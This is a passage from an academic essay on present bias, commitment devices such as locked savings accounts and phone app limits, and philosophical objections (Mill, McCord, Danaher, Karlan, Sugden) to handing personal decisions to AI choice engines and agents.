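Present bias, which Sunstein wants choice engines to counteract, can reverse a person's preference as the moment of choice approaches. Suppose another hour of videos on Tuesday night is worth 6 to Ruth and waking up rested on Wednesday is worth 10. She gives full weight to anything she can have immediately and half weight to anything later, no matter how much later.

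| | Value on Sunday | Value on Tuesday at 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Another hour of videos on Tuesday night | 3 | 6 |
| Waking up rested on Wednesday | 5 | 5 |

On Sunday, the videos and the sleep are both in the future, so she counts each at half its value and prefers the sleep. By eleven on Tuesday, the videos are available immediately and count in full, while the sleep still counts for half. She now prefers the videos, although she has learned nothing new about them or about Wednesday.

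Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. If Ruth instead halved the value of everything for each day she had to wait, the videos would be worth 1.5 and the sleep 1.25 on Sunday, and 6 and 5 on Tuesday. She would prefer the videos on both days. She would plan to stay up late, do so, and have no use for an app that closed at half past ten. A commitment device helps only people who know that their weighting changes as a reward gets close.

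In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin looked for such reversals among bank clients in the Philippines. They asked people to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 pesos in a month, and about fifteen minutes later to choose between the same sums in six and seven months. Using follow-up questions to measure each person's impatience, they found that about 27.5% were more patient about the distant choice than the near one. But 19.8% reversed in the other direction, which present bias cannot explain. Ashraf and colleagues attributed most of those answers to noise, and some of the 27.5% are presumably noise too, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how common present bias is.

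### A locked savings account

The same researchers tested whether people would accept a restriction on their own money. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank on the island of Mindanao, then worked with the bank to offer a new account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients who opened the account could not withdraw their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in a documented emergency. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the only reason to choose it. The bank's marketers visited both this group and a second group to urge them to save and set a goal, but did not offer the second group the account. A control group received no visit.

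Of the 710 people, 202 (28.4%) opened the account. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, which suggests that at least some people wanted the account because they knew their own weakness. The researchers found no clear effect for men. Most clients also bought a locked money box that only the bank had a key to. Only two chose automatic transfers into the account. The others often declined because they did not use their other accounts regularly enough.

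After a year, the average balance of people who had received the offer, including those who turned it down, had grown by 411 pesos more than the control group's. This was only about $8, but roughly 81% of their previous average balance at the bank. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the average gain over the group that received just the marketing visit could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer on a measure less sensitive to a few big savers. People who got the offer were about six percentage points more likely than the marketing group to have raised their savings by more than a fifth.

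Half of the accounts never received another deposit after the opening one, so many people who accepted the lock had little money locked up. But 110 accounts with a fixed date reached that date, and the owners of 109 left the money where it was. This is some evidence that they still approved of the arrangement, although people with only 100 pesos in the account may not have thought about it.

Other savings trials, with various designs, also found gains. J-PAL (2021), a research network that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, reviewed twelve evaluations of twenty-one commitment savings products and concluded that no one product suits everybody. *When Commitment Fails* evaluated another Philippine account, which let clients set their own penalty for missing an instalment. Average savings rose a great deal, but the average doesn't show how many clients had to pay the penalty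 they had set.

### Limits on the phone

A phone that blocks an app is closer to Ruth's problem than a bank account is. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020, mostly to measure how much of people's phone use comes from habit and poor self-control. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily limit for any app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most of the group could not override a limit on the spot.

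Using the limits was optional and unpaid. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that returns to the experiment, reports that 89% of the group set them. In the original paper, 78% still had limits that constrained them in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group as a whole spent 22 minutes a day less than the control group on social media, YouTube and web browsers, a drop of 16%. On average, its members would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

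People in experiments sometimes accept a restriction to please the researchers, or because they have not thought about it. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for twelve weeks, whereas the earlier research that raised this doubt looked at a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. The people who used limits most also tended to report more trouble with their phones. Together, these points make a good case that participants wanted the limits. However, the 89% figure does not predict what phone owners in general would do, because the surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Few people use the similar tools that most phones already have.

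The benefit of limits is harder to establish than the demand for them. People with limits and people paid to cut down both reported that their screen time came closer to their ideal. People with limits also reported fewer signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep or staying on longer than they intended. But their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Paying people $2.50 for each hour of reduced use cut use much further, by 56 minutes a day, and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. Allcott and others found in 2025 that an extra five weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved a related measure by about 0.05 standard deviations. Limits seem to help people spend their time as they had planned, but there is less evidence that they make people noticeably happier.

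Six weeks after the payments ended, people the researchers had paid were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. That gives some support to Danaher's idea that a craving may fade once a filter stops feeding it, although here the researchers used payments instead of a filter. Allcott and colleagues estimate, from an economic model fitted to the experiment, that poor self-control, made worse by habit, accounts for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate varies widely between participants. It was over a hundred minutes for 13% of them and under ten minutes for 22%, who would therefore gain almost nothing from a limit.

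The experiment also predates the spread of feeds like Ruth's. Allcott and colleagues note that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, and that their volunteers were not typical Americans. They also found that people underestimated how much they would use their phones, even right after being reminded of their recent use, and people who do not foresee a problem will not ask for a device to prevent it.

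### How hard the lock should be

A lock that opens at once hardly constrains people, but one that nobody can open may trap them on an evening when they have a good reason to change their minds, and they may then give it up altogether. Allcott and colleagues therefore let some participants extend a limit immediately, made others wait two, five or twenty minutes, and did not let the rest extend it at all. The researchers still regard the right amount of friction as an open question.

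A short delay can counter present bias while leaving the decision to Ruth. If she has to wait twenty minutes for her videos, and that is long enough to make them feel like a future pleasure, their value falls from 6 back to 3. Sleep is still worth 5, so she goes to bed. If her sister calls at eleven to say that she is on television, the videos may be worth 20 to Ruth that night, and she can still choose to wait.

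Schelling had imagined something similar for smokers, a device that would hurt them if they smoked but that they could switch off with three hours' notice. He knew of people who followed such a rule on their honour. They seldom gave notice, and when they did, they almost always withdrew it before the three hours were up. This is an anecdote, but it suggests people can find it easier to keep a promise when they know they can get out of it.

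### Which self an agent serves

Phone Dashboard only had to count minutes, but an AI agent that answers letters, pays suppliers or arranges a working week constantly receives new instructions, some of which will conflict with old ones. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (2026), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Michael Schrage argues that such an agent by default follows whichever self is giving instructions at the time.

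Schrage's example is a chief financial officer who approves seventeen recommendations from an AI agent after midnight, before a call with investors. The approvals are genuine, but they may reflect a wish to empty the queue rather than the priorities the officer set for the quarter. Schrage worries that an agent perfectly faithful to its principal, the person it acts for, may still serve the wrong principal, because one person can contain several principals with different priorities. Economists who study delegation usually worry instead that an agent will pursue its own interests at the principal's expense.

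He proposes to settle the matter in advance with a charter, a standing instruction that sets out what the agent may do alone, when it must ask, and how the user can override it. Under his sample charter, the agent must not automatically put the latest instruction above commitments the user made deliberately. When the two conflict, it must show the user the earlier commitment, the new proposal and the downsides of each. For an important decision, it must ask what has changed, such as an assumption, the standard of success, a constraint or a trade-off, rather than just ask the user to confirm.

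The agent also keeps a log of overrides. Suppose the officer has told it to flag any supplier contract whose price rises by more than 5% on renewal, then late one night tells it to push one through anyway. The agent records that the price exceeds the threshold and that the officer has requested an override, and before acting it presents the conflict to the officer to resolve. Over time, the log would show how often the officer departed from plans and how those departures turned out. Schrage does not want people to try to eliminate departures, because some will be improvements.

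The most unusual of his proposals is "reflective escrow", in which the agent completes a task but holds back the result until the user submits a revised instruction. The revision has to change one of the same four things, so rewording the old instruction is not enough. Schrage would apply this only to consequential conflicts and let most actions go through. Even then, an officer who reviews a piece of work carefully and finds nothing to change would have to invent a change to get it released.

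Nobody yet knows whether the charter, the log or the escrow works. Schrage reports no trial of them and leaves the formal modelling for later. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where he is a fellow, describes the approach as theoretical. The savings and phone experiments do not show whether it would work, since they tested fixed locks that required no judgement about what a person meant. Schrage also proposes measures that are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Someone who revises one recommendation in seventeen is deferring to the agent about 94% of the time, and he concedes that this person could be an expert who rightly trusts a good tool or somebody who has stopped paying attention.

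He also considers the objection that people would not want to live like this, because constant deliberation about which self to obey could crowd out the unselfconscious activity that makes up much of a good life. He responds by reserving the method for strategic decisions, professional judgement and long commitments. That seems right, but it limits what the method can add to Whitehead's case for saving attention. Each time the escrow holds something back, the user has to use some of the attention that delegation was supposed to free.

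### Why the plan should win

The discussion so far has assumed that the system should side with the planner, but Shefrin and Thaler saw that a change of preference does not justify this on its own. They describe a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner, but at dinner time prefers meat. If he shops at three knowing that he will change his mind, the reversal itself is no reason to buy fish. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good. He has a reason to order by telephone at three, because he recognises his appetite at the table as a bias. Committing oneself is rational only if the earlier preference is in some sense the right one, and the model of present bias does not show that it is.

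Ruth on Tuesday night may resemble either man. If she regularly wishes on Wednesday morning that she had gone to bed, and would still say so on a calm afternoon, she resembles the man in the restaurant. If she enjoys the comedy and minds only because she thinks a serious person would be asleep, she is closer to the man in the fish example. Her wish not to want the videos is a second-order desire, but that alone does not give it authority.

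Schelling, who wrote as a smoker trying to stop, did not always side with the planner. He sympathized with people who starve themselves out of vanity but occasionally have a good meal in good company. He also mentioned the person who impulsively gives his overcoat to a shivering stranger and regrets it. As a boy, Schelling wanted to be a polar explorer and, to harden himself, went to bed with one blanket too few. He made that decision while he was warm, then woke up cold in the night and cursed his earlier self. The next evening, when he was warm again, he always made the same decision.

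Making a plan in advance protects people from craving, but it also makes them less aware of how unpleasant the plan will be, a weakness that the usual stories of temptation don't include. In the blanket example, the cold boy may have been impulsive, but he knew something about the night that he hadn't known when he was warm. Schelling similarly suspected that someone who resolves to run three miles before breakfast may have forgotten how unpleasant it is.

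Schelling's hardest case is a person who asks a friend to let them die if they suffer certain injuries, and to ignore any later change of mind. If that person then begs to live, the friend has to decide which request is authentic, and Schelling does not claim to know how. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students a similar question about how the crew could know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer the answer is fairly easy, because the bones of earlier listeners lie heaped on the Sirens' beach. People who commit themselves to a diet or a career seldom have such clear evidence that their plan is sound.

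Schrage accepts that none of a person's selves has a natural right to rule the others. He bases the charter's authority on how the person wrote it. They must have deliberated, committed themselves explicitly, written it at some distance in time from the temptation, and been willing to judge it by its results. This resembles Dworkin's view that a person's approval of their own motives counts only if it came about in the right way. Schrage's account works well for Ruth's evenings. She set her limit on a Sunday, after talking it over, and she can check after a month whether she sleeps better.

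Schrage's procedure is less neutral than he suggests, because one of his tests is distance from the moment, and a decision made on the spot fails it however good the decision is. Any charter that told the man to keep his overcoat would override his decision to give it away. The procedure also cannot identify a bad plan made calmly. A person can deliberate for weeks before starting a cruel diet, write the rules down, and judge the results by weight alone. Schrage's last condition, willingness to be judged by outcomes, would expose the mistake only if the person also measured something besides weight.

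He does have a good answer to the complaint that charters are rigid. He thinks a system that held people to everything they once wanted would stop them from changing as people. Pat, who held on to beliefs about marriage that the evidence no longer supported, shows how that can happen even without software. The sample charter therefore lets the user reconsider and reverse earlier decisions. The agent's task is to make clear whether the user is revising a plan deliberately or drifting away from it.

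But the officer is tired when answering the agent's question at eleven at night. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, and ended up eating token sandwiches as he left the ski slopes so that he could smoke on the drive home. An officer who wants to go to bed can just as easily type that an assumption has changed, or have another program type it. Unlike a demand for reasons, a delay would give the officer some distance from the wish to be finished. Schrage's scheme would be stronger if it included both a delay and a demand for reasons.

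A delay would help less with Ruth's career. Suppose she writes a charter in October telling her adviser to keep her working towards nursing school, then tells it to stop in March, after several weeks of thought. The adviser can show her what she wrote and ask what has changed. She might answer that she now cares more about being home in the evenings. The charter allows her to change her standard of success in this way, but she might give the same answer if she had lost her nerve.

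## The objection that people become self-governing only by choosing

Ruth needs judgement to tell a change of mind from a loss of nerve, and on one influential view people develop judgement only by using it. If that view is right, she would lose some practice whenever she handed over a choice, even when the system chose well. More accurate recommendations would therefore not answer the objection.

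### Mill's argument from exercise

Mill gives the classic statement of this objection in *On Liberty* (1859), where he criticizes conformity to custom. He thinks people of his time ask what others of their station usually do, and hardly ever what would suit themselves. He grants that custom deserves some deference, because it is evidence of what others have learned from experience. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. A custom can also be sound in general and wrong for a particular person. Even when it suits him, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of his distinctively human abilities.

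A careers adviser with data on millions of working lives, and on Ruth's own, might overcome the problems of narrow experience and poor fit, but Mill's point about development would still stand. He holds that perception, judgement and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. In his view, people who let the world choose their plan of life need only an ape's ability to imitate, while those who choose for themselves have to observe, foresee, gather material and discriminate between options, and then need firmness and self-control to keep to their decision.

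Mill concedes that a person who lets others choose his plan of life might still end up on a good path and out of harm's way. "But what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" he asks. He imagines automatons that could build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. For Mill, developing one's powers is part of living well, whatever else it leads to, so he doesn't need to show that imitators choose badly.

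Mill's claim that people exercise judgement only in making a choice seems too strong. Ruth also exercises judgement when she helps her sister think through a mortgage or argues with a friend about a film. Mill could reply that these cases demand less of her because she does not have to live with the result.

Mill himself also limits the argument. He says that the question "can only be one of degree", since nobody thinks people should live as if no one had learned anything before them. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he applies similar reasoning to public business, such as juries, local government and charities. He says citizens should often do this work themselves even when officials would do it better, "as a means to their own mental education", but he describes these as questions of development, not liberty. By the same distinction, his argument gives Ruth a reason to choose for herself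 but gives nobody else a reason to make her do it, so it is compatible with Sunstein's complaint about forcing people to choose.

### McCord's answer to liberal AI

Sunstein draws on Mill mostly for the claim that people know their own circumstances best. In *Brave New Nudge*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Brendan McCord replies that this leaves out half of Mill's argument. He notes that Sunstein himself finds something "romantic" in *On Liberty* beneath the discussion of knowledge but doesn't build on it. McCord takes the romantic half to be the claim that making choices shapes the person who makes them.

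He makes a parallel complaint about Sunstein's use of Hayek. People create the local knowledge that Hayek prized as they deal with uncertainty and bear the consequences, so it isn't already there for somebody to collect. Nobody yet knows whether Ruth could stand night shifts, for example, and a few weeks on a ward would settle it better than any amount of data about her.

McCord mainly objects that Sunstein judges choice engines by whether they improve welfare and keep options open, both of which measure agency rather than autonomy. Autonomy, in McCord's strict sense, means setting one's own standards for judging the options. Someone who accepts an engine's advice on a car may well get a better car than she would have found alone. But if the engine did the weighing, she has had no practice in working out what she cares about in a car. McCord agrees that this is trivial if it happens once.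 If it happens with every significant choice for ten years, he expects her judgement to deteriorate while she remains formally free and her measured welfare stays high.

This is why he thinks a right to opt out cannot protect autonomy by itself. To refuse advice sensibly, Ruth has to be able to see that it is wrong for her. He probably goes too far in suggesting that opting out would mean nothing if she couldn't see this, since she could still leave a site because a friend warned her about it or a newspaper exposed it. But she would then be depending on other people's judgement.

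McCord also predicts that people used to deferring to a benign engine will be the least able to notice when one starts to exploit them. He expects the capacity for self-rule to become more unequal too, because people with strong habits of deliberation will use engines as tools while others let engines decide for them. He gives no direct evidence for either prediction, though both are plausible if judgement fades with disuse.

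The complaint is older than AI advisers. The New Republic quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who ended a critique of Sunstein's work on nudging by wishing that somebody could make him a better chooser. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) answered such critics by arguing that people keep their agency as long as they keep their freedom of choice. Like Danaher, he adds that some design of people's options is unavoidable. His favourite example is satellite navigation, which helps drivers reach their own destination and does not penalise them for ignoring its directions. In a related paper, he argues that many nudges teach people something and that the rest can work alongside consumer education.

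Satellite navigation helps with means, because the driver has already picked the destination, so it is a poor model for advice about whether to become a nurse, when Ruth is still deciding which ends to pursue. Sunstein accepts that designers put autonomy at risk if they disregard people's ends or make it hard to opt out. But both tests apply to one choice at a time, and the harm McCord describes could build up through hundreds of choices that each pass.

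Sunstein is more convincing when he warns against arguing in the abstract, because an objection to defaults may not apply to reminders or information. McCord's essay treats cars, medical treatment and careers alike. A comparison site that explained why a plan suited Ruth's prescriptions might teach her something about insurance, but she would learn nothing if it simply enrolled her.

### The deference loop

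McCord thinks that deference, once it starts, tends to increase. He describes the process as a ratchet, and it has five steps:

1. A system chooses better than Ruth does in some area, which gives her a good reason to follow its advice.
2. Because she follows the advice, she gets less practice at choosing.
3. Without practice, her judgement in that area gets worse.
4. The gap between the system's choices and her unaided choices widens.
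5. She now has a stronger reason to defer than she had at the start, so she defers more.

In the earlier insurance example, Ruth's own mistakes cost her an average of $400 a year and the site's cost her $250. Suppose that after five years of accepting its picks, she has forgotten how deductibles work, and her mistakes would now cost her $600 a year if she chose alone. The site's advantage has grown from $150 to $350 only because she has become worse at choosing. Someone who looked only at the money would conclude that the site was serving her better every year.

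The loop can run without anyone acting badly, and Ruth does something sensible each time round. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes much the same process and explicitly assumes that the AI acts in people's best interests. Krook argues that once the AI decides far better than people can, they must either submit to it or keep choosing for themselves and get worse results, which becomes illogical. Krook compares this to conservatorship, which puts people who cannot manage their own affairs under a guardian. Krook also expects institutions to start favouring machine decisions and resisting human ones, which would put pressure on people who wanted to keep choosing.

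Deciding for oneself is illogical only if results are the sole reason for doing it. Krook denies that they are, claiming in the same paper that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. Someone who cares about staying competent therefore has a rational way to break the loop. Ruth could choose her own plan every third year to keep in practice. On the original figures, that would cost her about $280 each time, including the extra hours, and she might reasonably think it worth the money.

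The loop also depends on the third step, a claim about psychology. Ruth's judgement might fade slowly, or she might get enough practice elsewhere, perhaps by using the evenings she saved to think about nursing. McCord cites early experiments with students and programmers, but these measured how well people performed particular tasks and gauged their own performance, more than how well they judged what mattered to them.

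McCord believes that a person's standards can change as well as their skills. He calls it "constitutional drift" when a person gradually adopts the system's priorities. Each choice the system helps with shapes what she wants next, until her wants match its recommendations. To her, this feels like becoming more rational. The match does not prove that anything has gone wrong, because long-married couples also come to want what the other suggests. But in a good marriage, each partner influences the other and can ask the other to explain.

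### Which lost skills matter

Nicholas Carr's objection to automation, which Danaher calls the degeneration argument, offers psychological support for the third step of the loop. Psychologists have found that people remember and understand material better when they have to work at it. Carr infers that people will remember and understand less when software does the work for them.

Defenders of technology often answer by pointing to Socrates, who worried in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would ruin people's memories. Danaher thinks this reply is too quick, because people can laugh at Socrates only now that they know how writing turned out, and AI assistants may change how people think in quite different ways. He also discusses David Krakauer's distinction between tools that train their users and tools that replace them. Skilled abacus users can still calculate without one because they have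 learned to picture it, whereas relying on a calculator does not make people better at arithmetic without it. Krakauer thinks AI assistants mostly resemble the calculator.

Danaher thinks losing a skill matters only if the skill is especially valuable or if the damage spreads to other kinds of thinking. Carr argues that it does spread, because the internet has already made people so distractible that AI assistance will compound a general decline. Danaher takes this worry seriously but does not find it decisive. When thinking is useful only for its results, he sees little loss as long as people have access to systems that do at least as well. People would suffer if those systems broke down, but he thinks this would happen so rarely that keeping up the old skills could be a waste of effort.

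That is convincing about budgeting but less so about judgement. A user can usually tell when a calculator breaks, but Ruth needs judgement to notice when a careers adviser has started to give bad advice, because it keeps giving advice either way.

The abilities on Mill's list, such as foresight, discrimination and self-control, are also general. If choosing insurance trains them, delegating that choice meets both of Danaher's conditions, because the abilities are valuable and losing them would affect the rest of Ruth's life. If it trains her only to read insurance policies, Danaher is right that she can let the skill go. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how much practice at one kind of decision improves a person's ability to make others. Since exercising an arm does little to strengthen the legs, Mill's comparison with muscles does not help his case.

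### Thinking that is already automatic

Danaher also argues that critics of delegation overlook how much people do without thinking. A learner driver has to attend to every movement, but an experienced one can drive while planning dinner. Psychologists call this automaticity, and even Carr accepts it. Yet a habit bypasses conscious intention just as an app does. If someone answers a partner's "I love you" by reflex, it is hard to see why that is better than having an app send the reply, at least if the value of the words lies in consciously meaning them. Danaher calls this the paradox of internal automaticity.

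Danaher considers three answers critics could give. They could accept that thoughtlessness is a problem wherever it occurs. They could say that people control their own habits more than they control a company's software, but Danaher points out that culture also instils many habits, such as automatic deference to social superiors. Or they could favour habits for their deeper biological and cultural roots, which will not satisfy anybody who wants a justification. He thinks the paradox weakens the objections to AI assistants but doesn't defeat them.

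A published reply to Danaher denies that internal automaticity, such as habit, is equivalent to the automaticity of outside software. It argues that a large amount of internal automaticity is good because it is essential to people's sense of autonomy. People approve of some of their habits on reflection, while others come from socialisation or evolution. Outside software has no such standing, and its makers may serve interests other than the user's. A navigation app, for example, might direct a driver past a business that had paid for the traffic. The reply still accepts that using assistants is sometimes worth the risk.

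Mill could also answer that Ruth developed her habit by exercising her judgment. She can see at a glance that a set of accounts is wrong because she has examined thousands of them, and a program that checked accounts for her would leave her with no comparable ability. People usually pick up automatic deference to superiors without judging anything, but Mill objects to that too, since unthinking custom was his original target. He can therefore accept, without weakening his argument, that thoughtlessness is a problem in people's own habits as well as in their reliance on outside aids.

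### Achievement and authenticity

A related objection holds that people find meaning in their lives partly by being responsible for what they do. Delegation can weaken that responsibility without much harm, as in Danaher's example of the robot vacuum cleaner. The philosopher Evan Selinger raises the harder case of apps that send affectionate messages to a partner on a schedule. He argues that part of the value of such a message is that the sender was thinking of the other person at that moment. Danaher finds this objection formidable but narrow, because it applies only where the value of an act lies in consciously performing it. It doesn't apply to using a phone to divide a restaurant bill, for example.

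Achievement comes mostly from doing things, and less from choosing them. If an adviser suggested nursing to Ruth and she qualified, she would still have passed the exams and worked the night shifts herself. She could not take credit for the idea, but many people enter a profession because a teacher suggested it, and their careers are still their own.

Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, is more concerned with whether a choice fits the chooser's values. Karlan uses the philosopher David Brink's definition, on which people act authentically when they act on ideals that they sincerely accept, on reflection, at the time. Karlan defines autonomy separately, as choosing freely and rationally. A philosopher who despises corporate law but freely joins a firm for the money is autonomous in this sense but inauthentic. If autonomy means living by one's own standards, as in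 McCord's argument, an inauthentic choice is one way to fall short of it.

One of Karlan's examples is close to Ruth's situation. Georgia, a graduate student, is deciding whether to leave philosophy for law school and is committed to hearing a fair range of views first. She searches online and finds articles that favour law school. Unknown to her, a group of law schools has paid the search company to rank those articles higher. Karlan concludes that her decision is inauthentic even if every article is accurate, because the search kept her from making the balanced inquiry she was committed to.

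Karlan then changes the story so that nobody has paid, and the search engine shows Georgia the same articles because it predicts she will find them useful. Karlan wants to call this version less troubling, and offers four conditions that make inauthentic decisions likely: the decision is complex, the algorithm contributes a moderate amount, its workings are opaque, and the user knows little about it. But these conditions seem to hold equally in both versions, so they cannot explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that somebody manipulated Georgia in the first version, which is an ordinary complaint about autonomy.

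The conditions are still useful as a warning, and Ruth's conversations with her careers adviser could easily meet all four. Karlan recommends learning how such systems work in general, preferring ones whose reasoning people can follow, and sometimes not using them. Karlan also asks why anyone facing a decision as important as Georgia's would rank a quick search above the advice of friends and family, who can explain their advice and answer for it. Ruth can ask a chatbot for its reasons too, but these may not be what produced its advice.

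Karlan also raises the possibility that someone who always settles a certain kind of question by consulting an algorithm will eventually have no values of their own on that subject, apart from valuing the algorithm. This would make matters worse for Mill's side. The algorithm's advice would have nothing to conflict with, so a test that only compared people's choices with their values would not detect the loss, even though it would be greater than Georgia's.

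### Dignity and the weight of a decision

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even when the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She is writing about judges, doctors and citizens, who decide about other people. She argues that a defendant facing prison deserves a judge who understands what the sentence means for their life and takes responsibility for it. This part of her argument does not obviously apply when Ruth decides about her own life, because no other person is failing to recognise her.

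Susienka's claim about the decision-makers applies better here. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she holds that people flourish partly by taking "effective responsibility" for themselves and their societies. If they hand over weighty decisions, their capacities weaken and they may come to feel that they have nothing to contribute. Much of this depends on Mill's premise that unused capacities decline. Susienka adds that somebody should feel the seriousness of a decision and take responsibility for it. If Ruth followed a program's instruction to retrain and then hated the work, she could tell herself that the choice had not been hers.

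She could avoid that without refusing advice. Susienka criticises people who pass on an AI's conclusion without endorsing it as their own, but Ruth could examine the adviser's reasons and decide whether she accepted them. Sunstein appeals to dignity for nearly the opposite purpose, to defend choice engines. Appealing to dignity does not by itself settle whether Ruth should defer, since we can respect her either by honouring her decision to delegate or by expecting her to decide for herself.

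### Judgement and drudgery

Mill's list of faculties suggests a rough way to tell which choices are worth making oneself. A choice exercises judgement when Ruth has to decide what matters to her and how much, or stick to that decision under pressure. Once she has decided, any searching, adding up or filling in forms that remains is drudgery.

Choosing insurance involves both drudgery and judgment. Ruth adds up figures all day at work and will learn little from estimating her costs under sixty plans. But whether to pay forty dollars a month more for a wider choice of hospitals depends on how she feels about risk and illness. A site could do the sums and leave that question to her, which would save most of the time and preserve most of her practice in making judgments. The two tasks can't be fully separated, because people sometimes discover what they care about during the drudgery. Ruth might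 not realise that she wanted good mental-health cover until she read a plan that lacked it.

Choosing each clip in her video feed would take very little judgement, so she loses almost no practice when the app picks the next one. Mill would worry more about her tastes, since he feared that people who never consult their own inclinations end up without any. The app that locks at half past ten is a harder case for him, because he counts firmness and self-control among the faculties that choosing exercises, and the lock spares her from needing them. But she was hardly exercising self-control on the nights when she gave in, and setting the limit on Sunday took foresight. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less, the drop in use lasted, which gives no sign that outside help had weakened their self-control, although a payment differs from a lock.

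Mill's argument applies most directly to Ruth's choice about nursing, because that choice concerns her plan of life. Even here he would let her consult the adviser, because he regards other people's experience as evidence. Her task is to find out which parts of it apply to her. The adviser could tell her how many people who retrain at about forty finish the course, and what they say about it five years later. She would still have to weigh that against her salary, her evenings and her reasons for wanting to leave accountancy.

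She may face a choice like the one about nursing only once in twenty years, so she has to develop her judgement through smaller decisions, such as whether to take on a difficult client, move house or give up a course. She would still have plenty of these if she delegated only her insurance. If she delegated most of them too, she might come to the decision about nursing with little experience of making up her own mind. An adviser could give her some of that experience by asking her to write down what she thinks, and why, before it shows her its recommendation.

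## The objection that there is no settled preference for the algorithm to serve

Suppose Ruth does write down what she thinks about nursing before the adviser shows her its recommendation. On Sunday, after a good week, she writes that she would miss the steadiness of accountancy, but on Thursday, after a dull one, she writes that she cannot face another twenty years of invoices. She may be confused about what she wants, or she may have no definite preference. The case for delegation has mostly assumed that people have reflective preferences and that a good enough system could find them. Some economists and philosophers doubt that people always have such preferences, and if they are right, better data will not always help.

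### An inner agent nobody has found

Sunstein wants choice engines to recommend what people would choose if they were informed and unbiased. Economists and philosophers call the general method preference purification. Someone using it attributes conflicts among people's actual choices to errors, then works out what those people would have chosen without the errors.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the method assumes a picture of the person that psychology does not support. In this picture, a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, which the economist tries to see through. But behavioural economics began partly with the recognition that people's mental processes need not produce consistent choices. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Infante and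 colleagues argue that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do, yet nobody has described a process that would give the inner agent its preferences.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. One group of students chose between a mug and each of a range of sums of money. Another group received mugs first, then said whether they would sell them for each of the same sums. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the two figures seem inconsistent. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

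Even a perfect reasoner might not have a single valuation, though a defender might answer that they would. Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. To rank cake against fruit, he also has to decide how much health a given pleasure is worth, and greater intelligence may not settle that. If it doesn't, he makes no reasoning error by following his inclination towards whichever is more prominent. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

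Even if rationality requires a person to always have a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up for Joe, because nobody could discover one by studying him.

### Two ways of correcting the same person

The mug problem can arise in insurance too. Suppose the comparison site has narrowed Ruth's choice to two plans. One costs $40 a month more and covers more hospitals, but they are otherwise identical. When she had the more expensive plan, she said she would give it up only if doing so saved her at least $60 a month. In a year when she had the cheaper one, she said she would pay at most $25 a month to upgrade. Her health and income were the same both times.

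One choice engine treats her $60 figure as the error, because people overvalue what they already have. It uses $25 as her true valuation, recommends the narrower plan and saves her $480 a year. Another treats the $25 figure as the error, because people shopping for insurance concentrate on the premium and fail to imagine being ill. It uses $60 and recommends the wider plan. Both engines correct for a plausible bias, and either recommendation could be defended as what Ruth would want on reflection. More medical data would not settle which is right, because both engines already use the same estimate of her likely bills. Asking her again might not help either, if her answer still depends on whether she is asked about gaining hospitals or losing them.

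A third engine could take the midpoint, $42.50, and recommend the wider plan by a margin of $2.50. Infante and colleagues would accept this as "regularisation", their term for adjusting inconsistent data to fit a model somebody needs to use. They compare it to mapping unemployment by home address, where the economist has to put people with two homes somewhere. They object to presenting the result as a truth about the person. A site that told Ruth her answers conflicted and that it had used the midpoint would largely avoid this objection.

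### Better off, as judged by themselves

Sunstein does not think he needs to assume an inner rational agent. He and Thaler propose that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein answers Sugden's criticisms in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) by distinguishing three kinds of case.

In the simplest kind of case, people already have a clear goal and the nudge helps them reach it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. In the second kind, people know they have a self-control problem. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic pictures on the packets get him to quit. Sugden agrees that such cases meet the standard but doubts that many people would admit to the problem. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some self-control issue. He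 calls this result preliminary. The wording of his question probably raised the figure, since he began it by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, "whether large or small".

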